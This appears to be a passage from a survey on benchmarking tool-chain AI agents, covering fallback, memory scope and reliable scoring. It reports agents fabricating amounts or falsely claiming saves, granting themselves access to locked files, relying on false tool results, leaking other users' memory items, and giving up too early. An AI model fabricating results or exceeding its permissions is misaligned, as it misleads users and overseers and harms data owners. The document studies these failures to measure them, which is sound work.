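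On 100 simulated tasks, this orchestrator succeeded in 98.8% of runs, compared with 94.5% for one that only retried. The gap widened to 94.0% versus 85.3% when each system had only one recovery attempt. Removing the classification step lowered success from 99.3% to 95.7% in runs with a nonzero fault rate, so the benefit doesn't come only from trying more often.

The verifier mattered most for silent failures. In a test with plausible but false tool results, 17.6% of the orchestrator's answers were wrong without the verifier, and none were wrong with it. The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the faults followed fixed templates and the tasks had known answers, whereas a verifier checking a new invoice doesn't have the right total in advance.

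Suresh Babu and Agrawal simulated the model's behaviour in these tests. When they used a live model on 15 tasks, their orchestrator, the retrying one and one that replanned from scratch all succeeded every time. The design is promising, but there is little evidence yet of how much it helps a real model.

### A test unit for fallback

A benchmark primitive for fallback needs five parts. The table specifies them for the two invoice examples.

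| Part | The converter is down | The spreadsheet write times out |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked route | The main rate service returns an error | The first write returns a timeout |
| Permitted alternatives | Retry, use a second service with the same kind of rate, or enter the amount in euros | Read the sheet, and write again if the row is missing |
| Forbidden side effects | A dollar amount based on an invented or outdated rate | A duplicate row, or a change to another row |
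| Required disclosure | A change of service, or the missing conversion | Whether the row is confirmed, missing or uncertain |
| Limit on attempts | Three calls to the main service | One further write |

The permitted alternatives have to be explicit, because the same action can be a clever recovery or a violation. RetryRealistic normally prevents agents from changing the permissions on a file that they can't read. When Kaynar and colleagues allowed this, DeepSeek-V4's success on those tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. An agent that gave itself access to a locked file in a company's accounts would be a security problem.

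Each case should come in several versions. For the converter, the service could recover after one retry, stay down while the second service works, or stay down along with every other source of rates. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use a similar design for text-based agents in *Bench2Robust*. They argue that purely random faults make it hard to tell good decisions from luck. For example, if each retry has a 50% chance of success, all three retries will fail 12.5% of the time, so an agent can make the right decision and still fail. Fixing in advance which call succeeds avoids this.

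The spreadsheet case needs two versions with the same timeout message, one in which the row is in the sheet and one in which it isn't. An agent that always retries the write fails in the first, and one that always assumes success fails in the second. Checking the sheet works in both. A third version could block access to the sheet, so the right response is to report the uncertainty.

The benchmark should count four outcomes separately:

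- **Correct completion:** the agent enters $1,375 through a permitted route and discloses what it has to.
- **Honest partial completion:** it enters €1,250 and says that the conversion is missing.
- **Honest stop:** it enters nothing and explains why.
- **Fabrication:** it enters an amount without a valid source, or says that it has saved the row when it has no evidence of this.

A run that loops until it reaches the limit or ends without a report belongs in a separate category. RetryRealistic counts runs with no answer as honest failures, which makes agents look more forthcoming than they are. Forbidden side effects also need a separate count, because an agent can enter the right amount twice and truthfully report both entries.

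The best outcome depends on the version. Suppose half of the converter cases have a working second service and the other half have no source of rates, so the agent should stop. One agent always stops. Another switches to the second service when it can and invents a rate when it can't. Both make the right choice in 50% of cases, but the second puts an invented figure in the accounts in the other 50%, and a benchmark shows this difference only if it counts each outcome separately.

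Whether an agent should get credit for stopping is controversial. Chen and colleagues tested seven models on ten sets of tasks, and 69 of the 70 combinations did worse when tools failed, by up to 46.7 points. They left out impossible tasks because existing scoring programs give no credit for a correct stop. They also did not reward stopping when they trained a model, since it might learn to give up too early. A benchmark can largely avoid rewarding agents that give up too early by pairing each impossible case with a solvable one, because an agent that always stops fails every solvable case.

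A program can check the rows and the call log, but judging what the agent disclosed may need a person or a model. The short list of outcomes helps make those judgements consistent. When Kaynar and colleagues had two models sort runs into detailed kinds of behaviour, the models agreed on 67% of them. With only three outcomes (correct, fabricated or honest failure), they agreed on 94%.

### Does handing over to a person count?

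Researchers disagree about whether an agent has recovered if a person has to finish the job. Xu counts a recovery as successful only if the system reaches the right state "without operator intervention". Suresh Babu and Agrawal list escalation among their recovery actions, along with delivering less and stopping. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark for accounting work, treats it as an error if an agent neither retries nor uses an available and appropriate fallback. By that standard, an agent that asks for help while a backup rate service is working has probably failed.

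The definitions differ partly because they serve different purposes. Xu's definition suits an orchestrator that should restart on its own, but it would be a poor rule for an agent that lacks the authority to choose an exchange rate and should ask instead.

Conversely, an agent can appear reliable because people do its work. In *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough*, Bai, Ding and Taylor (2026) asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 how they would handle healthcare tasks as problems accumulated. Across 120 simulated cases, the number of plans that depended on a person to complete the core task rose from 0 to 54 and then to 88. At the most difficult stage, all 120 plans called for human help, but only 62 included a concrete request to a particular role or team. The models only wrote plans and made no real tool calls, and Bai and colleagues did not judge whether each request was appropriate.

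They suggest that a proper handover needs a named recipient, a specific request, the relevant evidence, a statement of what the agent will keep doing, and confirmation that the person has taken over. For the spreadsheet, the agent could tell the accounts clerk that the write timed out and that it can't read the sheet, and ask the clerk to check for a row with $1,375 before adding one. The agent should also say that it won't write again until the clerk replies.

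A benchmark can accept a handover to a person as a correct fallback when the agent has no permitted way left to finish the task, or when a person should make the decision. It should still report handovers separately from tasks the agent finished itself, and report how much work the handovers leave for the person. To test whether the person has taken over, the benchmark also needs a real or simulated user who can answer.

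## How can a benchmark test whether an agent uses only the memory that belongs to the task?

A benchmark can plant items in an agent's memory, only some of which belong to the task, and then check which ones the agent retrieves and which affect its tool calls. Several recent tests do parts of this for text-based agents, but tests of image and audio memory have only begun to do so.

### Context, working files and long-term memory

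Old information can reach a tool call from the context, working files, or long-term memory. The context is everything the model receives for its next step, including the user's request and recent tool results. Working files are those saved by earlier steps of the same task, such as the upright photo and the crop. Long-term memory lasts from one session to the next and might contain past invoices or a client's preferences.

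*Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (Guo, Jiao et al., 2026) defines memory as the mechanism that determines what survives and when it can return to the context, so a retrieved image is both a stored item and part of the current context. A working file can also reach a tool without entering the context, as detector boxes can in OpenVLHarness, so a test has to log what the tools receive as well as what enters the context.

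### Leaked, outdated and ignored items

Memory scope limits an item to a user, project, task and period. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents with lasting memory, treat permission to influence an action as a separate property. For the invoice, the boundaries could look like this:

| Boundary | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| User | This customer's invoices | Another customer's invoices |
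| Project | This year's accounts | A draft budget for next year |
| Task | The crop of this total | A crop from the previous invoice |
| Time | Today's exchange rate | Last month's rate |
| Permission | Bank details, used for a payment the customer approved | The same bank details, used in a report to someone else |

An agent can make three kinds of memory error. It can use a leaked item, which is one that belongs to another user, project or task, or that the agent has no permission to use. It can use an outdated item. Or it can ignore an item that is current, permitted and necessary. For example, the agent might retrieve a note that this supplier writes numbers in the European format but not pass the format to the parser, so $1.38 can still end up in the spreadsheet.

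Ignoring an item that is still in memory is different from having lost it. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, gives the example of an instruction never to call a production database directly, which can disappear after an agent has summarised its history several times.

Three unsuitable items could enter the invoice chain as follows. The right entry is still $1,375.

| Item | How it enters | Amount in the spreadsheet |
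|---|---|---|
| Last month's rate of $1.05 | The agent finds the rate in long-term memory and skips the rate service | $1,312.50 |
| Another customer's invoice for €980 | An image search returns it because it has the same layout | $1,078.00 |
| A superseded crop that shows "250,00 €" | The agent makes a better crop, but the text reader gets the old file | $275.00 |

Age alone doesn't determine whether an item is outdated, since the crop may be only seconds old. The other customer's invoice may be current.

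### Why question answering misses these failures

LongMemEval and MemoryAgentBench, two widely used benchmarks, mainly test whether a system can answer questions about a long text history. LongMemEval's histories have about 115,000 tokens, and its questions cover facts from several sessions, changes over time and cases where the system should decline to answer. According to *DMV-Bench* (2026), MemoryAgentBench has 2,071 question-answering tasks of up to 1.4 million tokens each, and some of the tasks involve conflicting information. Both benchmarks can catch an outdated fact that ends up in an answer, but they miss an unsuitable item that the system retrieves if it doesn't change the answer.

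Recall and precision, which M³-Bench calculates for tool calls, can reveal when an agent retrieves memory items that the task does not need. If a query requires 2 items from a memory of 35, a system that returns all 35 has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 2/35, or about 0.06. A capable model may still pick out the right two and answer correctly. If several customers share the memory, the other 33 items could include another customer's invoices.

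Ding and colleagues examined 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that 269 deal with retrieval, but only 66 deal with forgetting. The retrieval benchmarks they review score whether the right content comes back, not whether it stays within scope, so a correct value from outside the requester's scope would pass. None of the twelve representative benchmarks they compare in more detail, including LongMemEval and MemoryAgentBench, scores a privacy or consent boundary. But the survey does not cover every benchmark, and PrecisionMemBench, which it discusses separately, does test scope.

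### Lists of required and prohibited items

PrecisionMemBench scores what a memory system returns before any model writes an answer. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Evaluation of LLM Memory Retrieval* (Flynt, 2026) describes its 89 cases, 77 of them single queries and 12 of them checks within longer sessions. Each case specifies the user, the active project or subject, and the query. It can also list items the system must return, items it must not return, and the only items it may return. One mistake on any list fails the case. Some cases use the same name in two projects, replace an old decision with a new one, or put another user's data in the store.

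The table gives average precision and recall for six of the thirteen systems, and how many of the 43 cases that require a search each system passed.

| System | Precision | Recall | Cases passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenure | 1.00 | 1.00 | 43 |
| Open Knowledge Format agent | 0.47 | 0.91 | 18 |
| Supermemory | 0.22 | 0.71 | 4 |
| Gbrain | 0.14 | 0.17 | 5 |
| Plain vector search | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0 |
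| Mem0 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0 |

Mem0 retrieved nearly everything the task needed, but on average about 94% of what it returned was not needed. In the session tests, where the conversation leaves its original subject for eight turns and then returns to it, 94% of Mem0's results came from the off-topic turns.

Flynt also built Tenure, the system with the perfect score, and the main test store has only 35 items. Tenure searches by names and aliases, which many of the cases were designed to test, so its lead could be much smaller on other data. Default settings may partly explain Mem0's low precision. For each of two queries that Flynt describes in detail, Mem0 returned 18 items when only 2 were required, so even a perfect ranking would have had a precision of 2/18, or 0.11. Returning fewer items would improve precision, but it would not enforce a boundary between users, since even one item from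 the wrong user is a leak. AgentMemory failed the cases on keeping users apart.

A benchmark should also test whether a memory system returns the items a task needs, because a system that returned nothing would never leak. Gbrain passed 20 of 25 cases that mostly test filtering, and all 9 in which the right result was to return nothing, but it found only 17% of the items it needed.

### An old note against a current source

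Retrieving unsuitable items does less harm if the model can tell which ones to use. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, tested this on four Qwen3 models (0.6 to 8 billion parameters) using 300 text scenarios. In half of the scenarios, a current source gives the right value and a stored note gives an old one. For example, a calendar lists a meeting in Room B, but the note lists Room A. The calendar entry is text in the prompt, so the model doesn't call a tool.

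With a plain note, the largest model never followed the old value, and the smallest followed it 19% of the time. When Hu and Ramachandran made the note look as convincing as they could, partly by giving it a newer date, the largest model followed it every time and the smallest 63% of the time. In a separate experiment that varied four features of the note, a newer date raised this rate by 56 percentage points for the largest model and 26 for the smallest. A date one day newer caused most of this effect.

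A person might also trust a note written after the calendar entry, so following the newer date is not an obvious mistake. The benchmark counts it as wrong because it defines the calendar as authoritative, and a fair test has to make that rule clear to the agent. For the invoice, the instruction could be to take the rate from the rate service even if a stored note has a later date.

Adding the source and date to each item raised the largest model's accuracy from 41% to 95%, but raised the smallest model's only from 49% to 79%. Removing the old item before the model received it brought all four models' accuracy to between 95% and 100%. These are small models, and the results may not hold for larger ones. The three smaller models followed the same wrong item more often when Hu and Ramachandran labelled it as a document, so the problem isn't limited to memory.

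### Having the right fact and not using it

The opposite mistake is to ignore a correct item. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) measures this with text-based agents that use simulated tools for customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. A user mentions a fact, such as an agreed refund, in one session and may revise it in a later one. In the test session, the agent has to act on the latest value. A program checks that the agent can't find this value anywhere in that session except in its memory. In the pilot experiments, agents without memory solved none of these tasks.

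Mishra and Mishra then checked, for each way of storing memory, whether the correct value appeared in the arguments of the agent's tool calls. One method searched past sessions and ranked them by similarity to the request. On tasks with a revised fact, this search returned the correct value in 55 test sessions, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them, a failure rate of 45%.

The true rate is probably lower, because a person who reviewed 100 runs disagreed with the program on 7, and in all 7 the agent had used the value in a form that the program didn't recognise. The search also often returned the old value with the new one, so in some of the 25 failures the agent may have used an outdated item rather than overlooked a correct one. Memory that replaces old values avoids this conflict. Across three models and three kinds of work, agents with such memory solved 70% to 100% of the tasks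 with revised facts, compared with 30% to 95% for agents using similarity search.

An agent may also have a good reason not to act on what it remembers. In a small test with Claude Opus 4.8, the agent quoted the agreed refund but asked for a supervisor's confirmation, because the only record of the agreement was its own earlier messages. Mishra and Mishra consider this request arguably correct. The agent completed 75% of the tasks even with the full history, while the three main models completed all of them. A benchmark needs to specify whether a stored item is enough to authorise an action, or a cautious agent will be scored as if it had forgotten the item.

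Changes left over from earlier sessions also distorted the results of the benchmark's early runs. Some agents issued the refund in an earlier session, as soon as the user mentioned it, so the test session looked like a success before it began. The benchmark now counts a success only if the required change happens during the test session. In the invoice example, a row left over from an earlier run could mislead an evaluator in the same way.

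### Five risks scored separately

*MemRiskBench* (Jiang, Yuan and Li, 2026) tests several kinds of memory failure with 120 scripted text episodes. A program checks each run's memory use, tool calls and replies. The table gives the lowest and highest results among five small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

| Risk | Episodes passed, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Using an outdated item | 15 to 19 |
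| Resolving a conflict wrongly | 14 to 20 |
| Leaking an item across users or tasks | 1 to 10 |
| Using an item after the user has revoked it | 15 to 21 |
| Forgetting a restriction, such as "do not send" | 21 to 24 |

Jiang and colleagues' abstract mentions a model that may leak data in 4% of episodes, but in the results table 4% is a pass rate. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, passed 1 of the 24 leakage episodes, or 4%. It did not necessarily leak data in the other 23, because the standard scoring also counts a refusal as a failure, even when refusing is the safe choice. The differences between models on leakage were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

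These results are little evidence of how often agents leak data in practice, but they are a good reason to report separate scores. Qwen2.5-1.5B passed 71 of the 120 episodes, including all 24 on restrictions, but that total doesn't show how badly it did on leakage.

### Images and voices

Tests of multimodal memory mostly examine whether a system can find old information. Guo and colleagues survey 82 benchmarks and evaluation methods, a few of them text-only. Only 7 of the 82 directly test conflicting memories, and only 2 have labels for where the evidence came from. The survey's six general categories of memory ability cover changes over time, but not whether an item belongs to the right user or task.

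A test that uses images must first ensure that the agent needs them. In DMV-Bench, an agent visits a simulated shop over several sessions and later has to recall visual details that never appeared in text. *Retrieved but Not Delivered* (2026) describes a check from another benchmark, MemLens, in which two leading models fell below 2% accuracy on questions that depended on image evidence once those images were removed. Without a check like this, an agent could pass by reading a caption. *MemEye* (2026) reports that earlier benchmarks rarely tested for this shortcut.

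Images also make it harder to define what an agent must not use. In *MemLeak*, Wang and Zhang (2026) deleted facts about invented users, along with every image tagged to those facts. A model could still recover 36 of 300 deleted facts (12%) from images tagged to other facts, and none without images. One user had deleted a preference for diving in warm water, but the remaining pictures included a dive watch and a coral reef. Searching the content of the images and deleting related ones lowered the rate to 2%, but also removed 21% of the images that users wanted to keep. Most of the images were computer-generated, so the rate for real photo collections could differ.

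Prohibiting particular files is not always enough, because a permitted file can contain prohibited information. For example, a photo of one customer's invoice may also show another customer's invoice on the desk.

With speech, the system may first have to work out whose memory to use. *From Voiceprints to User Entities* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with LoCoMo-ID, a set of synthetic spoken conversations in which the system isn't told who is speaking. In recordings with added noise and other distortions, a system that kept each speaker's first voice sample unchanged created almost seven profiles per real speaker. Updating the samples when the match was close reduced this to fewer than four and raised question-answering accuracy by 11.6 points. However, Zhang and colleagues found that answers can improve even when some links between users are wrong. If a customer phones in a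 correction to an invoice and the system files it under someone else, it may still answer questions about other invoices correctly.

### A test unit for memory scope

A benchmark primitive for memory scope starts with items that the benchmark's makers seed in long-term memory or the working files before the run. Each item is either permitted or prohibited, and some of the permitted items are required. In this version of the invoice task, the request doesn't say which spreadsheet to use, so the agent has to get its location from memory.

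| Seeded item | Set | Evidence that it influenced a call |
|---|---|---|
| The location of this customer's spreadsheet | Permitted, required | The row goes to that spreadsheet |
| A note on the supplier's number format | Permitted | The parser's arguments include the format |
| Last month's rate of $1.05 | Prohibited for this conversion | The rate appears in the converter's arguments |
| Another customer's invoice for €980 | Prohibited | A tool receives that file, or the amount 980 |
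| The superseded crop | Prohibited | The text reader receives that file |

Let Q be the required items, X the prohibited items, R the items that reached the model or a tool, and U the items that influenced a tool call. The benchmark then makes four separate checks:

- **Missed:** an item is in Q but not in R.
- **Ignored:** an item is in Q and R but not in U.
- **Retrieved out of scope:** an item is in both X and R.
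- **Used out of scope:** an item is in both X and U.

The values should make it easy to trace a mistake to its source. Three possible amounts (1,250, 980 and 250) and two possible rates (1.10 and 1.05) give six different totals. If the spreadsheet shows $1,029, for instance, the agent multiplied the other customer's invoice amount by last month's rate.

Tracing values won't catch every influence. The other customer's invoice could lead the model to crop the wrong part of this one without any of its numbers appearing in a call. To detect this, the evaluator can run the task again with a harmless item of the same kind in its place and calculate

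influence = P(wrong call | prohibited item) − P(wrong call | harmless item)

If the agent makes the wrong crop in 9 of 50 runs with the prohibited invoice and 1 of 50 with a blank form, the invoice's estimated influence is 16 percentage points. The comparison needs repeated runs because an agent's calls vary from run to run. The same method could detect the influence of a wrong value from an earlier step, like the polluted context in OrchestraBench.

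How serious an out-of-scope retrieval is depends on the item. If an agent retrieves another customer's invoice, it has already accessed data it shouldn't have, even if it then enters the right amount. Retrieving last month's exchange rate does no harm if the agent uses today's rate for the conversion. The old rate could even help the agent notice a possible error, such as the service returning 1.01 when last month's rate was 1.05. The benchmark should therefore specify, for each prohibited item, whether the agent must not retrieve it at all or may retrieve it but not use it for a particular purpose.

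Each case also needs a counterpart in which a prohibited item becomes permitted. For example, the user could ask how the exchange rate has changed since last month, or an accountant with access to both customers' files could ask for a comparison of their invoices. A system that avoids leaks by retrieving almost nothing would fail these cases. The prohibited items should be plausible matches. *VoxMem* (2026), a benchmark for spoken memory, does this by adding sessions on the same topic with different details.

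Two control runs help interpret the results. In the first, the agent's memory is empty, so it shouldn't be able to find the right spreadsheet. If it can, the location is available somewhere else and the case doesn't test memory. In the second, the memory holds only the permitted items, and the agent should usually succeed. If it uses prohibited information in this run, that would mean one of the permitted items contains it.

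Checking what an agent retrieved requires the orchestrator's logs, which the developer of a commercial agent may not provide. Without the logs, an evaluator can still detect whether the agent used the retrieved memory from the tool calls, the final spreadsheet and the paired runs. But if the agent retrieves another customer's invoice and then ignores it, the evaluator would miss the leak.

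## How should a benchmark of whole tool chains be built so that its scores can be trusted?

A benchmark can test type agreement, fallback and memory scope carefully and still report a misleading score. A planned fault may never occur, a failed run might have failed even without the fault, or a judge may misread the record. Most evidence of these problems comes from text-based agents, but the problems are not specific to text.

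### Evidence that the agent never saw

Suppose the text reader returns "1.520,00 €" and $1,672 ends up in the spreadsheet, although the item prices add up to €1,250. The benchmark can report that the agent ignored the item prices only if the agent had seen them before it used the wrong amount. It may have received only a cropped image of the total.

He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, measured how much this condition matters. They injected four kinds of fault into τ-bench's airline and retail tasks and tested five models. For each run, they recorded when valid evidence against the false value became visible to the agent (T_E) and when the agent first used the affected fact (T_S). The evidence was in time if

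T_E < T_S

The evidence was valid only if it concerned the same object as the faulty result and came from a source at least as authoritative. It also had to be unaltered by the fault and sufficient to contradict the false value without relying on anything only the evaluator knew.

The fault took effect in 1,189 of 1,191 runs. One kind of fault made a tool report that it had changed a flight booking when it hadn't, which an agent could discover by reading the booking again. The main analysis covers 141 runs with this fault, and agents relied on the false report in 101 of them. In 57 of those, the agent never saw the contrary evidence. In the other 44, the agent saw it before using the false report in 17 runs and only afterward in 27.

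The agents therefore relied on the false report in 72% of runs, but they could disregard the contrary evidence only in runs where they had it in time. The results for each model imply that there were 57 such runs out of 141, and the agents relied on the report in 17 of them, or 30%. They relied on it in all 84 of the others. DeepSeek-V4-Pro relied on it in all 30 of its runs but never saw the contrary evidence, so these runs can't show how it would have treated that evidence. The agents decided for themselves whether to look, so the comparison doesn't prove that seeing the evidence made them less likely to rely on the report.

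A small change to the interface can determine whether an agent looks at the evidence. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a cue to read the booking again was removed, and the number of runs in which the agent got the evidence in time fell from 54 of 115 to none. The number of runs in which it relied on the false report rose from 76 to all 115. A benchmark should confirm for each case that an agent can get the evidence in time by normal means, and then check in each run whether it did.

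Of the 27 agents that got the evidence late, 26 no longer stood by the false report at the end, but changing their conclusion did not undo anything they had already done. For example, an invoice agent that finds the right total after writing the row still has to correct the row.

With images, it's harder to establish what the agent has seen. The photo may be in the model's context but too small for the model to read the prices. An evaluator can test this by giving the same model the image exactly as the agent received it, in a separate run, and asking it to read the two prices.

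### Faults that never fire, or fire too often

A planned fault can fail to fire in many runs. In Kraishan's experiment, the two faults tied to a particular tool fired in only 71% and 74% of trials. A benchmark should report how often each fault fired and exclude runs where it did not fire from the recovery rate.

If every call has the same chance of failing, agents that make more calls meet more faults. Agents that are already struggling often make the most calls, so comparing runs with and without faults can overstate the harm the faults do. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave text-based agents school-level maths problems and a calculator that returned a wrong result in 15% of calls. For the model that looped most often, runs with a fault scored about 26 points lower than runs without one. The gap was 8.4 points when they compared runs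 only by whether the first calculator call was faulty, which was random. Placing the fault at a fixed point, such as the first call to the text reader, avoids this bias.

Some failures come from the servers that run the model. In a chemistry task with working tools, gpt-oss-20b scored 52% across all runs, but 97% when the benchmark excluded runs in which the server had returned the model's tool calls as plain text instead of passing them on. The 52% is useful because it is what a customer of that server would get, but only the 97% is a fair measure of the model. A benchmark that excludes such runs should report how many it excluded.

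### Clean runs that disagree

Even fault-free runs of the same task often end in different states. In Kraishan's experiment, 41.7% to 84.4% of runs matched, depending on the model. Setting the temperature to 0, which turns off random sampling, does not make results fully repeatable. When Adeniji and colleagues ran 432 questions twice at this setting with gpt-oss-20b, one run was right and the other wrong for 8% of the questions.

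A benchmark therefore needs repeated clean runs as well as repeated faulted ones. It should compare both with a known correct end state, not with a single earlier run:

effect of the fault = P(correct | clean) − P(correct | fault)

He et al. injected faults only into tasks the agent had already solved once. This avoids wasting runs on tasks the agent can't do, but the benchmark still needs a fault-free baseline. If an agent solves each task 80% of the time, 20% of its faulted runs would fail even if the fault had no effect.

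Clean runs also reveal false alarms, as long as the tools work in them. In Kraishan's experiment, some calls with no injected fault still returned errors, such as a login message, and agents treated those as problems 90% of the time. Counting these reactions as false alarms would have penalised correct behaviour.

### How many runs are enough

For a recovery rate p and a margin of error m at 95% confidence, the number of independent runs needed is about

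n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

With p = 0.5 and m = 0.05, this gives 384.2, or 385 runs. The fault has to take effect in all 385. If it takes effect 71% of the time, the evaluator needs about 385 / 0.71, or 543 runs.

That is enough to measure one kind of fault in one system. To measure the difference between two systems with the same margin of error, each needs about 769 affected runs, unless comparing them on the same tasks makes the estimate more precise.

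Repeated runs of one task are also not independent, because some invoices are harder than others. If each task runs k times and the outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (k − 1)ρ

With five runs per task and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, which raises the number of affected runs from 385 to 847 and the total to about 1,193. Adding new invoices is therefore better than repeating the same ones, although a few repeats are necessary to measure how much an agent's results vary between runs.

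Smaller tests can still detect large differences. With 100 affected runs, the margin is about ±10 points. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that an apparent difference between two configurations, found without repeated runs, shrank to 0.0035 on further testing, with an interval that included zero.

### Detectors and judges that misread a run

An agent can correct a bad tool result without visibly checking it. In one run by Adeniji and colleagues, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and the model continued with 6. It didn't call the calculator again or mention the error, so a detector that looked for repeated calls recorded no check. Depending on the model, agents silently corrected 10% to 85% of the faults whose effect the researchers could trace.

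The same detector also counted checks that had not happened, because it treated any repeated calculation as a check, even when the model was stuck in a loop. It agreed with a human reviewer on 83% of runs, mainly because most runs contained no check. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Two people who labelled a separate sample without seeing the detector's results agreed with each other no better.

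A program can determine which value reached the next tool more easily than whether the agent checked it, which may therefore be too vague a question for a benchmark. If the text reader returned 1,520 and the converter received the correct amount, 1,250, the agent corrected the error, whether or not it made a second call. But silent correction isn't always desirable, because the user doesn't learn that the text reader is faulty. A model that overrides its tools may also replace correct results, and clean runs would show whether it does.

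Model judges can make a real improvement look small. He and colleagues compared several automated methods with human labels. One of the best, which used a language model and a description of the fault, found 82% of the runs in which the agent had relied on the false value. It also wrongly flagged 16 of 30 faulted runs in which the agent had not. If the true rate of reliance is p, this judge would report about

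0.82p + 0.53(1 − p)

If a developer reduced the true rate from 50% to 20%, the reported rate would fall only from 68% to 59%. The judge wrongly flagged only 8 of 39 clean runs, so testing it on clean runs alone would have made it look much better. It also found the exact step where the agent first relied on the false value in only 51% of cases, too few to tell reliably whether the evidence came in time.

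Programs should therefore check values, calls and records wherever possible. Where a judge is necessary, giving it fewer categories to choose from helps. When Kraishan reduced three categories of response to two, the judge's agreement with a human rose from a kappa of 0.47 to 0.69. Benchmark makers should also validate the judge on runs in which the agent handled a fault well, because there the judge is likely to confuse the presence of a fault with a bad response to it.

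### Separating the model from the orchestrator

A benchmark that tests each model with only one orchestrator can't separate the model's effect on the score from the orchestrator's. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran five models with each of four orchestrators on three benchmarks. The table shows results for two of the models and two of the orchestrators on 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

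| Model | OpenHands | PI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 30.2% | 43.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 60.3% | 54.8% |
| Average | 53.2% | 45.2% | 49.2% |

Claude leads by 7.9 points with OpenHands and trails by 30.2 points with PI. Its lead with OpenHands is five tasks, which could be chance. The 38-point change in the gap is less likely to be chance, since the margin of error is about ±24 points even if the results are unrelated across systems. These two orchestrators show the largest contrast of the four, so a typical pair would differ less.

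Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, measure how well a model m suits an orchestrator h with

I_mh = Q_mh − Q_m − Q_h + Q

Here Q_mh is the pair's score, Q_m is the model's average, Q_h is the orchestrator's average and Q is the overall average. Claude with OpenHands scores about 9.5 points above what the two averages predict (57.1 − 43.7 − 53.2 + 49.2). In this small table, the fit between model and orchestrator matters more than the average quality of either.

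Multimodal tasks provide similar evidence. On Yao and colleagues' 26 tasks, Kimi K3 scored 28.1 out of 100 with Codex and 72.7 with OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol ranged only from 54.5 to 68.8 across seven orchestrators. Each combination ran once per task, so some of these differences may be due to chance. *MedicalHarness* (2026) separates variation in scores into four parts: the model, the orchestrator, the fit between them, and differences between repeated runs. A benchmark needs repeated runs to separate the last two.

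Logs can show why a pair of model and orchestrator does badly. Li and colleagues found 34 runs in which PI waited for a final command that never returned, because PI's command line has no default time limit. The model received no error to respond to. OpenHands stops a run after repeated identical failures, which ended 55 runs, 48 of them with Kimi K3. A benchmark should therefore record, for every fault, whether the error reached the model and whether the orchestrator let the model continue.

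### Scoring the calls and the side effects

*AgentOrch* scores both how an agent worked and what it changed. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOrch*, built it from 650 business procedures with 3,220 variants, using simulated versions of text-based services such as Slack and Salesforce. Each run gets five yes-or-no checks on its trace, or record of calls:

- The agent called the right tools the right number of times.
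- It called them in the prescribed order.
- The calls ran without unexpected failures.
- The required arguments were right.
- The run followed the right branches and ended correctly.

A sixth check, e, is 1 if all the required changes happened with nothing missing, duplicated or unintended, and 0 otherwise. With t₁ to t₅ for the trace checks, the main score is

A = ½ [(t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄ + t₅)/5 + e]

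A separate measure, final accuracy, requires both the right side effects and the right output. Claude Opus 5, using extended reasoning and choosing each step as it went, got the side effects right in 74.6% of variants, but its final accuracy was 55.3%. Its main score was 68.4%.

Averaging the trace score and the outcome score can hide what went wrong. An invoice agent that passes all five trace checks scores 0.5 if the spreadsheet fails to save the row, and so does an agent that writes the right row but fails every trace check. The benchmark should report the two scores separately.

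Liu and colleagues require the exact order because the task can include a business procedure, such as getting approval before a payment. This would be too strict for the invoice, where cropping before rotating can also work. For the invoice, the trace checks should cover whether each call was executable, whether any amount written had a valid source, and whether the agent did anything forbidden.

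Their check of the simulator is worth copying in any benchmark with simulated tools. They replayed the recorded correct calls through it without a model and got a main score of 98.5%, so the missing 1.5 points come from errors in the benchmark itself.

*AgentOrch* also shows why clean and faulted runs need the same tasks. Agents scored higher on its variants with injected faults than on those without, but the two groups contain different workflows and paths, so Liu and colleagues do not attribute the difference to the faults.

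### What published guidance covers

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides the main published guidance, a checklist in three parts. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means that a passing score indicates success. The third part covers reporting, including statistical uncertainty and comparisons with simple baselines.

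"Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks" applied its checklist to ten well-known benchmarks and found problems of task validity in seven, problems of outcome validity in seven, and gaps in reporting in all ten. An agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original τ-bench, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. Many of these tasks were deliberately impossible, and the benchmark counted any unchanged database as a correct refusal.

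Scoring programs can make even simpler mistakes. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a run in which the agent read a chapter it was supposed to summarise, then stopped. The benchmark's check marked the empty submission as invalid, but the agent still got full marks. Developers should therefore test a benchmark with an agent that does nothing before releasing it, and make sure that the scoring program confirms a submission is valid before scoring it.

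Several other items on the checklist apply directly to tool chains. The evaluator should reset all files and records between tasks, keep the answers out of the agent's reach, include a solver that proves each task possible, and check for changes outside the task. Zhu and colleagues also recommend stopping an evaluation when an outside service is interrupted, but a benchmark with injected faults should stop only for interruptions it didn't cause, so its log has to distinguish those from the injected ones. A chain benchmark also has to check whether a fault fired and whether the agent saw the evidence in time, because the outcome checks don't establish either.

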